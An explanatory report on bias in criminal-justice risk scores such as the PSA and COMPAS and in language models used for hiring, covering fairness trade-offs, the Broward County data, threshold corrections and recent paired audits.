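# Bias in AI decision tools and whether it can be corrected during use

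## What bias means in a decision tool and where it can be corrected

AI decision tools are computer systems that help people make consequential choices about others, such as whom a court jails before trial, whom a company interviews, or who gets a loan. Some are short formulas that produce a risk score. Others are large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which can read a whole case file and write a recommendation. Bias usually means a systematic difference in how a tool treats or misjudges people according to race, sex or some other group, and researchers have found it in both kinds of tool. The developer can try to reduce bias by changing the data or retraining the model. A court or an employer that buys the finished product usually can't do either, so it needs to know whether it can correct a biased output while using the tool.

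### One bail hearing, from the record to the appeal

Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old man for shoplifting. He has another open case and one misdemeanor conviction, and he missed one court date last year. He has never served a sentence. A judge must decide whether he waits for trial at home or in jail, and the court uses the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one of the best-known American risk scores.

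Under the *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), from the support organisation Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, court staff may use only administrative data, not anything a defendant reports in an interview. A missed court date counts if the court responded to it, for example with a warrant, even if the court later dismissed that case. It does not count if the defendant was in custody that day. The form has no place to record a reason such as a bus breakdown.

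The model then calculates his scores by adding points. Under the points table in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), his risk of a new arrest gets 2 points for being 22 or younger, 3 for the open case, 1 for the misdemeanor and 1 for the missed date. The total of 7 converts to a 5 on a scale from 1 to 6. If he had been 23 or older when arrested, he would have 5 points and a score of 4. Separate totals give him a 4 out of 6 for the risk of missing court and no "violence flag".

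The output goes to the judge. In Utah, according to the Utah State Courts' *PSA FAQs*, the calculation runs automatically when the jail books someone, and the judge has the report at the probable cause decision, the early check on whether police had grounds for the arrest. A local policy called a release conditions matrix matches scores to conditions of release. The judge also typically has information about the evidence and the defendant's job and family, and may hear from both lawyers. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the judge always makes the final decision.

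If the judge detains the defendant, his lawyer can ask a higher court to review the order and can recalculate the PSA score by hand, because the point values are public. Some appeals challenge the tool itself. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes State v. Loomis, in which a Wisconsin defendant objected on due process grounds to a sentencing score that took gender into account. The state's supreme court upheld the practice in 2016.

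The PSA is therefore decision support, because it supplies a score and a person decides. In an automated decision, the output takes effect without anyone deciding. The distinction depends on what people do as well as what the rules allow, since a judge who signs whatever the matrix recommends has effectively automated the decision.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, write the same chain in symbols. The tool computes a prediction f(X) from recorded facts X. The judge forms a prediction g(X, U, ε), where U stands for relevant facts outside the data, such as remorse, and ε for noise, such as fatigue. The judge then makes the decision D, which may also depend on other aims, such as deterrence. A bias in f(X) therefore affects the defendant only through D, and the judge may cancel it, pass it on, or add to it.

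### Three different things called bias

People who call a tool biased may mean any of three things, and a tool can have one without the others.

Unequal treatment means that two cases that differ only in group get different outputs. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) expresses equal treatment by a language model as P(y | g(d)) ≈ P(y | g(d′)), meaning that the probability of any output y should stay about the same when only the demographic detail in the input changes, from d to d′. Unequal error means that the tool is wrong more often about one group, or wrong in a more damaging direction. Inherited inequality means that the tool reproduces an unequal outcome already in the data, such as a difference in who gets arrested.

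In an invented example, a tool flags everyone with an earlier arrest as high risk and uses no other information. In each of two groups, 60% of people with an earlier arrest and 20% of people without one are later arrested. The groups differ only in how many members have an earlier arrest.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged (earlier arrest) | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, then rearrested | 30 | 12 |
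| Flagged, not rearrested | 20 | 8 |
| Not flagged, not rearrested | 40 | 64 |
| False positive rate | 20 of 60 = 33% | 8 of 72 = 11% |

There is no unequal treatment in this table, because two people with the same record always get the same result. Flagged people in both groups also have the same 60% chance of rearrest. Yet among people who are not rearrested, members of group A are three times as likely to be flagged. This unequal error comes entirely from the difference in earlier arrests between the groups.

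The table doesn't show whether there is also inherited inequality. If arrests track behaviour accurately, there is none, or at least none from policing. But there is some if police patrol group A's streets more heavily and so catch more of the same behaviour. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this problem label bias: black and white Americans who commit the same offence are often arrested at different rates, particularly for minor drug crimes, so a model that predicts arrests can overstate the risk of minorities. Even a tool that predicted rearrest perfectly would pass on every distortion in who gets arrested.

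Removing one kind of bias sometimes introduces another. Corbett-Davies and Goel studied COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in Broward County, Florida. Women with a score of seven reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. The score did not take sex into account, and it overstated women's risk. A version that gave women lower scores than men with the same record would be more accurate, but it would treat men and women unequally by design.

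Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, define bias as the violation of a standard of symmetry, and ask anyone who alleges it to specify which standard the system violates and whether that violation is bad. Much of the dispute over risk scores comes from not specifying these things. A model can also add to the bias already in its data. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, tried to separate the racial bias in the COMPAS data from whatever the model adds, and found that common models increased that bias.

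### How a language model differs from a risk score

A risk score is a weighted sum of recorded facts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that most instruments now in use rely on traditional statistical methods, and that the weights in the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) seem to come from a standard regression, rounded to whole numbers. The PSA has nine inputs, and the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) states that race, ethnicity and geography are not among them. Its scores can still correlate with race, because Black defendants in US data tend to be younger than white ones and so probably receive the 2 points for being 22 or younger more often. Age then acts as a proxy, a permitted input that partly reveals group membership. But the 2 points are published, so anyone can dispute them.

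The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build a language model. In pre-training, they run large amounts of text through a network of simple computing units and adjust the strengths of the connections, called weights, whenever the network makes a mistake. This produces a text predictor that can continue a passage plausibly. In post-training, they turn the predictor into an assistant by training it on chosen examples and rewarding outputs that people prefer, such as ones that follow instructions and respect certain norms. The user then supplies a prompt, which is all the text the model gets, including the instructions and, in a court, the case details. As the prompt passes through the network, every unit computes a number, called an activation. The activations change with each prompt, while the weights stay the same. Many recent models also write out intermediate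 steps before they answer, which is called written reasoning or chain of thought.

If someone gives such a model the shoplifter's file and asks whether to release him, anything in the text can affect the answer, including his name, his street and the way he speaks in the police interview. Deleting the word "black" from the file does not remove the information about his race, because these other details can still indicate it. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which ChatGPT, Claude and other models easily guessed personal characteristics of Reddit users from their profiles.

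A language model's output can also be harder to check than a single numerical score, because the bias may lie in the wording of a statement or summary it drafts. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026), a study of language models in policing, says a model could copy, for example, victim-blaming language from its training text or from officers' own statements. It warns that the people who review a draft might not notice social or cultural bias in it.

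### Where a user can step in

Correction during use means any attempt to take bias out of a decision after the tool exists, without retraining it. There are five places to try:

- the prompt, where a user can add an instruction to disregard race and sex, or ask for reasons before the answer;
- the information shown, from which a clerk or a program can strip names, addresses and other cues;
- the activations, which an engineer can alter while the model runs;
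- the output threshold, meaning the score at which a case counts as high risk;
- the human reviewer, who can check the recommendation and override it.

Bias in a language model can be corrected at all five points, at least when the output is a score or a ranking. Written advice has no threshold to adjust. The PSA has no prompt or activations, and its inputs are effectively fixed because the scoring manual requires every jurisdiction to keep the definitions that researchers used to validate it. Its bias can therefore be corrected during use only by changing the threshold or through the judge's decision.

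Setting a threshold requires a value judgment. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that if the harm of detention is c and the benefit of preventing a crime is b, a court that weighs only those two things should detain when the probability of a crime is at least c/b. If the benefit is twice the harm, the threshold is 50%. Someone has to choose those values, because data can't determine them. Moving the threshold for one group can make errors more equal, but the court then treats people with identical records differently. To lower group A's false positive rate in the table to 11%, the court could flag only about 17 of the group's 50 members with an earlier arrest, while still flagging all 20 such people in group B.

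Editing activations is the least familiar of the five. Lin and colleagues look for the units that contribute most to a skewed prediction, just before the model produces its next word, and hold them at a constant value. They argue that retraining a large model takes too much time and computing power, and that repeatedly rewriting prompts makes conversations longer and more expensive. The method needs access to the model's internals, which a court that rents a commercial model over the internet does not normally have.

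Human review works only if the reviewer actually checks the tool's advice. The obvious risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny.

Developers make changes to data and training before the tool is used. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe two such changes, removing correlations with group membership from the data and adding a fairness constraint during training. Both are easier to imagine for a table of defendants than for a large part of the internet. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Alice found a South American trip easy because she grew up in Portugal. Deleting "Portugal" makes the sentence ungrammatical, and replacing it with "a country" removes the reason her trip was easy. They add that a detail which should play no part in a loan decision, such as sex, can be essential in medicine. This is a point in favour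 of correction during use, because a bank can remove sex from its own prompts without removing it from a hospital's.

### What "cannot always be interrupted" might mean

One objection to using language models in court is that they carry biases that people cannot always interrupt. Mazaraki and Honcharuk (2025) state a strong version of this objection in the title of *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem*, arguing that models trained on past judgments inherit and sometimes amplify the biases in them. The objection can be read in at least three ways, which require different evidence.

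On one reading, nobody can detect the bias in the case at hand. A paired audit gives a tool many applications that are identical except for a cue such as a name. It can show that a model favours one group on average, but a judge has only one file. In principle, the court could run that file again with the name changed, and a different answer would be a warning. No one can run this experiment on a human judge. But it tests only the effect of the name. Anthis and colleagues object that a realistic comparison would change more than the features visible in the text, because a person of another group would often have had a different life and so a different record. Two kinds of study are relevant to this reading. Some test whether reviewers notice biased recommendations, and others check whether a model's written reasoning mentions the cue that changed its answer.

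Another reading is that a correction works in some settings and fails in others. This is all "not always" literally means, and one well-documented failure is enough to prove it, so the claim is not very informative. A court would need to know how often a given correction fails and whether anyone can tell when it has. The same correction should therefore be tested across several models, with different wordings and with files as long and messy as real ones, because success on a short, tidy test case is weak evidence.

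The strongest reading of the claim that bias cannot be corrected during use is that no correction exists. No number of failed attempts can prove this, since the next one might work, so it needs an argument from principle. A single correction that holds up in one well-defined use would disprove it. Anthis and colleagues come closest to an argument from principle, concluding that a language model that is fair across all populations, uses and groups at once is unattainable. They still recommend evaluation in specific contexts, and they cite work in which simply instructing models to avoid harmful outputs gave impressive results on tests of bias. They also concede that they did not develop their claims mathematically and that they leave open how far a model can partly satisfy measures of fairness in real settings.

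## Risk scores in criminal courts and the limits on making them fair

A public dispute over the COMPAS risk score in 2016 led researchers to prove a limit on how fair such scores can be. When two groups have different base rates, a tool whose high-risk labels are equally reliable for both groups must make unequal errors about them, unless it predicts perfectly. A court can change its thresholds to even out the errors, but then the labels stop being equally reliable. Nobody has proved mathematically that a language model cannot be fair to every group at once.

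### How the PSA and COMPAS produce a score

The PSA weighs the same record differently for each outcome. The 22-year-old shoplifter got his 5 out of 6 for a new arrest partly because of his age, which doesn't count toward his score for missing court. For missing court, the tables from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research give him 1 point for the open case, 1 for the misdemeanor conviction and 2 for the date he missed last year, and the total of 4 converts to a 4 on the six-point scale. For violence, he gets 1 point for the open case and 1 for the conviction, which is below the 4 points needed for a flag. The current charge affects only the violence points. If police had arrested him for assault instead of shoplifting, he would have received 2 more points and the flag.

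The open case adds 3 points to his new-arrest score, more than a misdemeanor conviction and a felony conviction combined, although no court has found him guilty in that case. According to *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*, researchers chose the factors by analysing criminal cases from hundreds of American jurisdictions to find the strongest predictors of each outcome.

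COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is harder to inspect. Its maker, Northpointe, which now does business as equivant, told ProPublica's reporters that its formula for predicting future crime includes education and employment, but it kept the calculation secret. *Machine Bias*, the ProPublica investigation that began the dispute, reported that the scores derive from 137 questions, answered by defendants or from criminal records. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant later objected that most of the 137 items measure a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score.

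Both tools are simple by the standards of current AI. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that researchers who tried to reconstruct COMPAS found something close to a weighted sum. They could identify only one machine-learning tool in real use for predicting crime, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) at Pennsylvania's parole board. Studies disagree about whether machine-learning models predict crime better than simpler ones. If they don't, one possible reason is that a few inputs such as age and criminal record don't contain many complicated patterns for a model to find.

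COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the software labels 1 to 4 as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. ProPublica counted every score above 4 as a high-risk prediction because Northpointe wrote in its guide that supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones. Lowering a threshold flags more of the people who will be arrested again, but also more of the people who won't.

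### The Broward County dispute

ProPublica used a public records request to get the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 people whom the county had assessed before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but not traffic tickets or arrests for missing court. ProPublica had two full years of information on 7,214 people. The table gives its counts for Black and white defendants and the base rates calculated from them.

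| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 = 44.9% | 349 of 1,488 = 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 = 28.0% | 461 of 966 = 47.7% |
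| Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 1,369 of 2,174 = 63.0% | 505 of 854 = 59.1% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. COMPAS had flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants among people who were not arrested again, and it had given white defendants low scores far more often among those who were. The gap remained when only scores of 8 and above counted as high risk, with false positive rates of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

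Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. According to *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), the company argued for predictive parity, which requires that flagged people reoffend at the same rate in each group, and showed that COMPAS met it. ProPublica's own table roughly supports this. COMPAS was slightly harsher on white defendants by this measure, since 37% of the Black defendants and 41% of the white defendants it flagged had no new arrest. Other critics preferred calibration, which requires equal reoffending rates at each score instead of only above one threshold. COMPAS also does well on this measure. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) found that among defendants with a score of seven, 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants reoffended.

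Northpointe complained that one of ProPublica's models made COMPAS look less accurate by including people with less than two years of follow-up. In ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, the reporters answered that this kind of model takes time into account and that they had used the most complete data possible. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) later identified a more serious problem in the two-year datasets ProPublica had put together, so the base rates in the table should be treated with some caution. The false positive rates are more reliable because ProPublica calculated them only among people with no new arrest, so having too many or too few rearrested people in the data would not change them.

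ProPublica and Northpointe both calculated correctly, but they measured different things. ProPublica counted how many of the people with no new arrest COMPAS had flagged, which matters most to a defendant who would not have reoffended. Northpointe counted how many of the flagged people had no new arrest, which a judge needs to know when deciding how far to trust a high score.

There are good reasons to want a score to mean the same risk for each race and to have equal false positive rates. If the same score meant a 60% risk for one race and a 40% risk for another, a judge would have a reason to treat people with that score differently by race. Unequal false positive rates lead directly to unequal punishment. Chouldechova shows that if flagged people get the harsher of two penalties and everyone else gets the lighter one, the average penalty among people who do not reoffend differs between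 the groups by the difference between the penalties times the difference between the false positive rates. If Broward County had jailed every flagged defendant for 30 days and released everyone else, Black defendants with no new arrest would have spent an average of 13.5 days in jail, and white defendants with no new arrest 7 days.

Longer criminal records explain only part of the gap. Among people with no new arrest, Chouldechova found that the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.7 times as high. The rest could come from inputs missing from the public data, such as employment, but nobody outside the company can check while the formula is secret.

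### Why the two measures conflict

Chouldechova's main result is that no version of COMPAS could have satisfied both sides, given the base rates in Broward County. The argument uses only the counts in a table like the one above.

Take a group of N people with base rate p. Then pN of them will have a new arrest, and (1 − p)N will not. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of the first set that the tool fails to flag, so the tool correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) people. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of all flagged people who have a new arrest, and predictive parity means that PPV is the same in each group. If PPV is 0.6, there are 4 wrong flags for every 6 correct ones. In general, the number of wrong flags is the number of correct flags times (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate:

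FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in both groups, and each group has 1,000 people. In the group with a base rate of 0.5, 500 people will have a new arrest, and the tool correctly flags 325 of them. With a PPV of 0.6, it also wrongly flags about 217 of the other 500 people, a false positive rate of 43.3%. In the group with a base rate of 0.4, the tool correctly flags 260 of the 400 people who will have a new arrest and wrongly flags about 173 of the other 600, a false positive rate of 28.9%. The rate is higher in the first group because it has more wrong flags and fewer people who are not rearrested.

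The size of the conflict depends on the gap between the base rates. If the second group's base rate were 0.48 instead of 0.4, its false positive rate would be 40.0%, and there would be little to dispute. In Broward County the base rates were 12 points apart. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while keeping PPV equal, would require the false negative rate for Black defendants to rise to about 70%. The tool would then miss most of the Black defendants who reoffend.

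*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a related result that doesn't depend on a threshold. It sets three conditions for a tool that gives each person a probability of reoffending. The probabilities must be calibrated within each group, people who will reoffend must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people who will not. A tool can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or it predicts perfectly.

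If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let x be the average score of people who won't reoffend and y the average score of people who will. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p(1 + x − y). If x and y are the same in both groups but p is different, the equation can hold for both only when 1 + x − y is zero. Then x = 0 and y = 1, so everyone who will reoffend gets a score of 100% and everyone else gets zero.

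Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. Equal base rates make fairness on every measure possible but don't guarantee it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two groups with the same average risk, one of which had more people at the high end. A single threshold still produced a higher false positive rate in that group.

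The theorem covers any way of assigning probabilities, including a judge's private estimates, so going back to unaided judges would not remove the conflict. It would make the conflict harder to see, because judges don't usually write their estimates down.

### How accurate the tools are

Risk scores are far from perfect predictors. The usual measure of their accuracy, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a tool gives a randomly chosen person who had a new arrest a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2021 systematic review by Desmarais and colleagues, which found values from 0.64 to 0.73 across six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. At 0.64, a tool ranks the pair wrongly about one time in three. A 2022 review by Fazel and colleagues covered nine tools used in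 sentencing and found values from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82. In studies with more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75.

Researchers use AUC because simpler measures can mislead. If only 5% of defendants reoffend, a tool that calls everyone low risk is right 95% of the time but identifies none of the people who reoffend. But AUC measures only how well a tool ranks defendants by risk. A tool that reported double everyone's true risk would have the same AUC as one that reported the true risk. Adding the same amount to every Black defendant's score would also leave the AUC unchanged if researchers calculated it separately for each race. Similar AUCs across groups are therefore weak evidence about the kinds of bias in dispute. ProPublica found almost identical values for COMPAS, 62.5% for white and 62.3% for Black defendants, in the same data that produced the false positive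 rates of 23.5% and 44.9%. Checking calibration would reveal both faults, but Fazel and colleagues found that very few validation studies report it.

Reviews of risk tools are fairly reassuring about race, but that may depend on the measure they use. Desmarais and colleagues looked at 11 studies and found that pretrial tools predicted about equally well across racial and ethnic groups in most of them, while three reported lower validity for defendants of color. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that this literature mostly relies on predictive parity, and that comparing error rates might have led to a different conclusion. COMPAS in Broward County is one example. ProPublica describes an older one, a 2006 study of 532 men on a work-release programme. In that study, another widely used tool, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, wrongly classed 42.7% of African Americans as high risk, against 27.7%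 of white men and 25% of Hispanic men.

Results from one place may not hold in another. *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023), from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the organisation that supports the PSA, notes that performance can vary widely with a tool's construction and the context, and that researchers urge courts to validate a tool locally before they adopt it. That advice is sound, and a local study should report error rates and calibration by group as well as AUC. Even then, it would count arrests or convictions rather than crimes, a weakness it would share with almost all the studies above.

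### What arrests leave out

A person who reoffends without being caught appears in the data as someone who did not reoffend. This happens often. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than those from another, the data will distort both the measured reoffending rates and any test of the tool's fairness.

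Measuring reoffending by arrests can make an accurate tool look biased against the group that police catch less often. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in each of two groups will reoffend, and that a perfect tool flags exactly those people. Police catch 40 of the 50 in group A and 30 of the 50 in group B. A researcher who sees only arrests will find base rates of 40% and 30%, although the two groups reoffend at the same rate. Among people who were not arrested, the tool flagged 10 of 60 in group A and 20 of 70 in group B, so its false positive rate will appear to be 17% for group A and 29% for group B. Changing the tool to equalize these rates would make it less accurate.

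Which group police catch more often depends on the crime. For minor drug offences, the earlier evidence pointed to over-arrest of Black Americans. According to *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), arrest rates vary widely between types of offence and between places, and for assault and robbery they are generally higher for white offenders. One explanation that fits the data is that police put fewer resources into the less serious violent crimes with Black victims. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite research in which the racial mix of people arrested for violent offences matched the mix inferred from victims' reports. Label bias is real, but applying one adjustment to every arrest can't fix it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest putting more trust in studies that predict missed court dates, because courts record missed dates themselves and the count doesn't depend on how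 many officers patrol a street.

### Why leaving race out is not enough

COMPAS, like the PSA, doesn't use race explicitly. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) argue in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that leaving race out is an ineffective safeguard while proxies remain. Age is a powerful proxy in COMPAS. After controlling for criminal record, race, sex and later arrests, ProPublica estimated that defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to score above 4.

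Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained a model to predict violent rearrest from the Broward County data, using every available input except race. It was slightly more accurate than COMPAS, with an AUC of 0.75 against 0.73, and adding race did not improve it. They then applied one risk threshold to everyone, set so that the court would detain 30% of defendants. This rule would have detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who had no violent rearrest, it would have detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The large gap in false positives therefore remained even though the model did not use race, in part because Black defendants were more likely to have earlier arrests.

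A developer could also delete the proxies, but accurate prediction depends heavily on some of them, such as age and earlier arrests. Discarding information can even be a way to discriminate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. Both races have a 20% base rate, and the court detains anyone whose risk is above 30%. The official uses criminal records to sort Black defendants into groups with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores the records of white defendants and gives them all 20%. The court then detains the Black defendants in the 40% group and no white defendants. These scores are perfectly calibrated, and the threshold is the same for everyone. The official could therefore use the same defence that Northpointe used for COMPAS, so passing a calibration test isn't enough to show that a tool is unbiased.

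### Separate thresholds for separate groups

A court can make error rates more equal across groups without changing the score, by setting a different threshold for each group. Hardt and colleagues worked out how to do this for any finished predictor. Setting the thresholds requires past data on scores, groups and outcomes, but applying them requires only each new person's score and group. For each group, an analyst plots the rate of correct flags against the rate of wrong flags at every threshold. To equalise a single error rate, the analyst then picks the threshold that gives the desired rate in each group.

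Equalising both error rates is harder, because moving a group's threshold changes both rates at once, and there may be no pair of thresholds, one for each group, that makes both rates match. Hardt and colleagues solve this by giving a group two thresholds. The tool flags everyone above the higher one and nobody below the lower one, and a weighted coin toss decides for the people in between. A lender might accept this, but it is hard to imagine a judge explaining to a defendant that he is in jail because of a coin toss. The method also can't make the tool better at predicting for anyone, so no group can have lower error rates than the tool can achieve for the group it predicts worst.

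If this correction gave Black defendants in the ProPublica table the same false positive and false negative rates as white defendants, about 70% of flagged Black defendants would have a new arrest, compared with 59% of flagged white defendants. A high-risk label would then indicate a different chance of a new arrest for each race, and white defendants would have the stronger complaint under Northpointe's test. Chouldechova still thinks that letting PPV differ may be the best option in some cases, since even a small difference in PPV gives a court many more combinations of error rates to choose from.

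Equalising error rates or detention rates between groups can also increase violent crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated this effect for 3,377 Broward County defendants. Every rule they compared detained 30% of defendants, and the baseline was the single threshold that prevented the most violent crime. Thresholds that equalised false positive rates led to an estimated 7% more violent crime by released defendants, and 14% of the people detained were low-risk defendants whom the baseline would have released. Equalising detention rates raised these estimates to 9% and 17%. The estimates are simulations from one county and use rearrests as an imperfect measure of violent crime. They also leave out long-term effects, as the researchers acknowledge. But the direction of the result doesn't depend on this dataset, because detaining the highest-risk defendants prevents the most crime for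 a fixed number of detentions, and separate thresholds depart from that rule.

The correction can remove a bias or add one, depending on why the scores differ, and the statistics may not reveal the reason. Hardt and colleagues construct two cases. In one, a lender's score relies partly on a stand-in for group membership, such as the language an applicant speaks at home. In the other, the score relies only on income, which determines who repays and differs between the groups. Most people would want to correct the first score and might leave the second alone. Yet the two cases can produce identical data on scores, groups and outcomes, so no test that uses only these data can distinguish them. A court would also have to know why the scores differ, which for arrests means knowing how the local police work.

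Threshold adjustment is the best understood of the five corrections during use, but it may be the hardest to defend in American criminal courts. Because separate thresholds treat equally risky people differently by race, Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect courts to apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The use of race is much harder to defend than the use of gender, which was at issue in State v. Loomis.

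Some options don't require knowing a defendant's race. One is to raise the threshold for everyone. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above as high risk, the gap between Black and white defendants' false positive rates fell from 21 percentage points to 11, although Black defendants went from being twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged to three times as likely. A higher threshold also misses more reoffenders, and Chouldechova cites estimates that put the cost of missing one at 2.6 to more than 15 times the cost of a wrong flag. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also suggest changing what a high score leads to, for example by supervising risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them. The tool would make the same errors about the same people, but wrongly flagged defendants would stay out of jail.

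## Where language models' biases come from and what recent audits find

A language model has no points table that shows how much a person's race counts, so researchers estimate the effect by experiment. Most of these experiments have been about hiring. A 2023 model from OpenAI favoured applicants with white-sounding names, while later models have slightly favoured Black-sounding names or shown no clear gap. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, seems to explain part of this change. But results also depend on how a person's group is signalled, what task the model is given and how many cases the audit includes. An audit that finds no bias is therefore good evidence only for uses close to the one it tested.

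### How a paired audit works

Economists used paired audits on human employers long before anyone used them on AI. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés that had either distinctively white or distinctively Black names. The résumés with white names got 50% more callbacks.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, replaced the employers with language models. They took 6,006 real American postings for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of applicants for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. In each prompt, the researchers told the model to act as a hiring manager, showed it one applicant and asked it to answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to arrange a phone interview.

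The callback gap is the percentage of white-named applicants who get a yes minus the percentage of Black-named applicants who do. Pairs in which both applicants get the same answer add nothing to it, so the gap depends only on the discordant pairs, where the answers differ. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from May 2023, produced these counts:

| Answers within the pair | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Yes to the white name only | 953 |
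| Yes to the Black name only | 443 |
| Same answer to both | 22,628 |

The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference of 510 pairs. If names made no difference, each of the 1,396 discordant pairs would be like a coin toss, and the two counts would differ by more than about 73 only one time in 20.

Whether a 2.12-point gap is large depends on the overall acceptance rate. Gao and colleagues note that it exceeds the 1.6-point gap that a field experiment found at 108 Fortune 500 companies. But GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of applicants, including roughly 92% of the white-named ones and 90% of the Black-named ones. That is a much smaller relative difference than in the 2004 study, where callbacks were rare. The relative difference is larger for rejections, since the model turned down Black-named applicants about a quarter more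 often than white-named ones.

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) describes the four-fifths rule, the official US test, under which a selection rate below 80% of the majority group's rate counts as initial evidence of adverse impact. GPT-3.5-turbo's ratio is about 98%, so it would pass despite this bias.

A paired audit also detects only unequal treatment. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, would show a gap of zero because a defendant's name is not one of its nine inputs, but the tool could still wrongly flag more Black defendants than white ones.

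### The reversal in newer models

Gao and colleagues tested 13 later models on the same pairs. None significantly favoured white names, nine significantly favoured Black names, and four showed no gap that the researchers could distinguish from chance. After a correction for testing so many models, seven of the nine still significantly favoured Black names. The table shows half of the 14 models. Positive gaps favour white names or men, and negative gaps favour Black names or women. The last column is the share of Black–white pairs that were discordant.

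| Model | Release | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) | Discordant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (null) | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (null) | +0.11 (null) | 7.4% |
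| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

Of OpenAI's three models in the table, the earliest favours white names, the next favours Black names, and the latest favours neither detectably. Gao and colleagues suggest that early models reproduced a pattern in their training text, that developers then overcorrected it in post-training, and that their methods have since improved. This is plausible for OpenAI, but it relies heavily on one model from 2023. Llama-3.3-70B showed no detectable race gap, while the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released four months earlier, had the largest in the audit. The newest model audited, GLM-5.1, has one of the larger gaps, so a buyer can't assume that a newer model is neutral.

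Other researchers have found a difference in the same direction using another study design. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, Prasanna Tambe and colleagues changed the names and pronouns in job applications and gave them to 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The models rated women and racial minorities slightly higher than white men. The result held when the researchers reworded the prompt and when they removed the interview transcripts, leaving only the résumés. The researchers warn against treating it as a fix for older discrimination.

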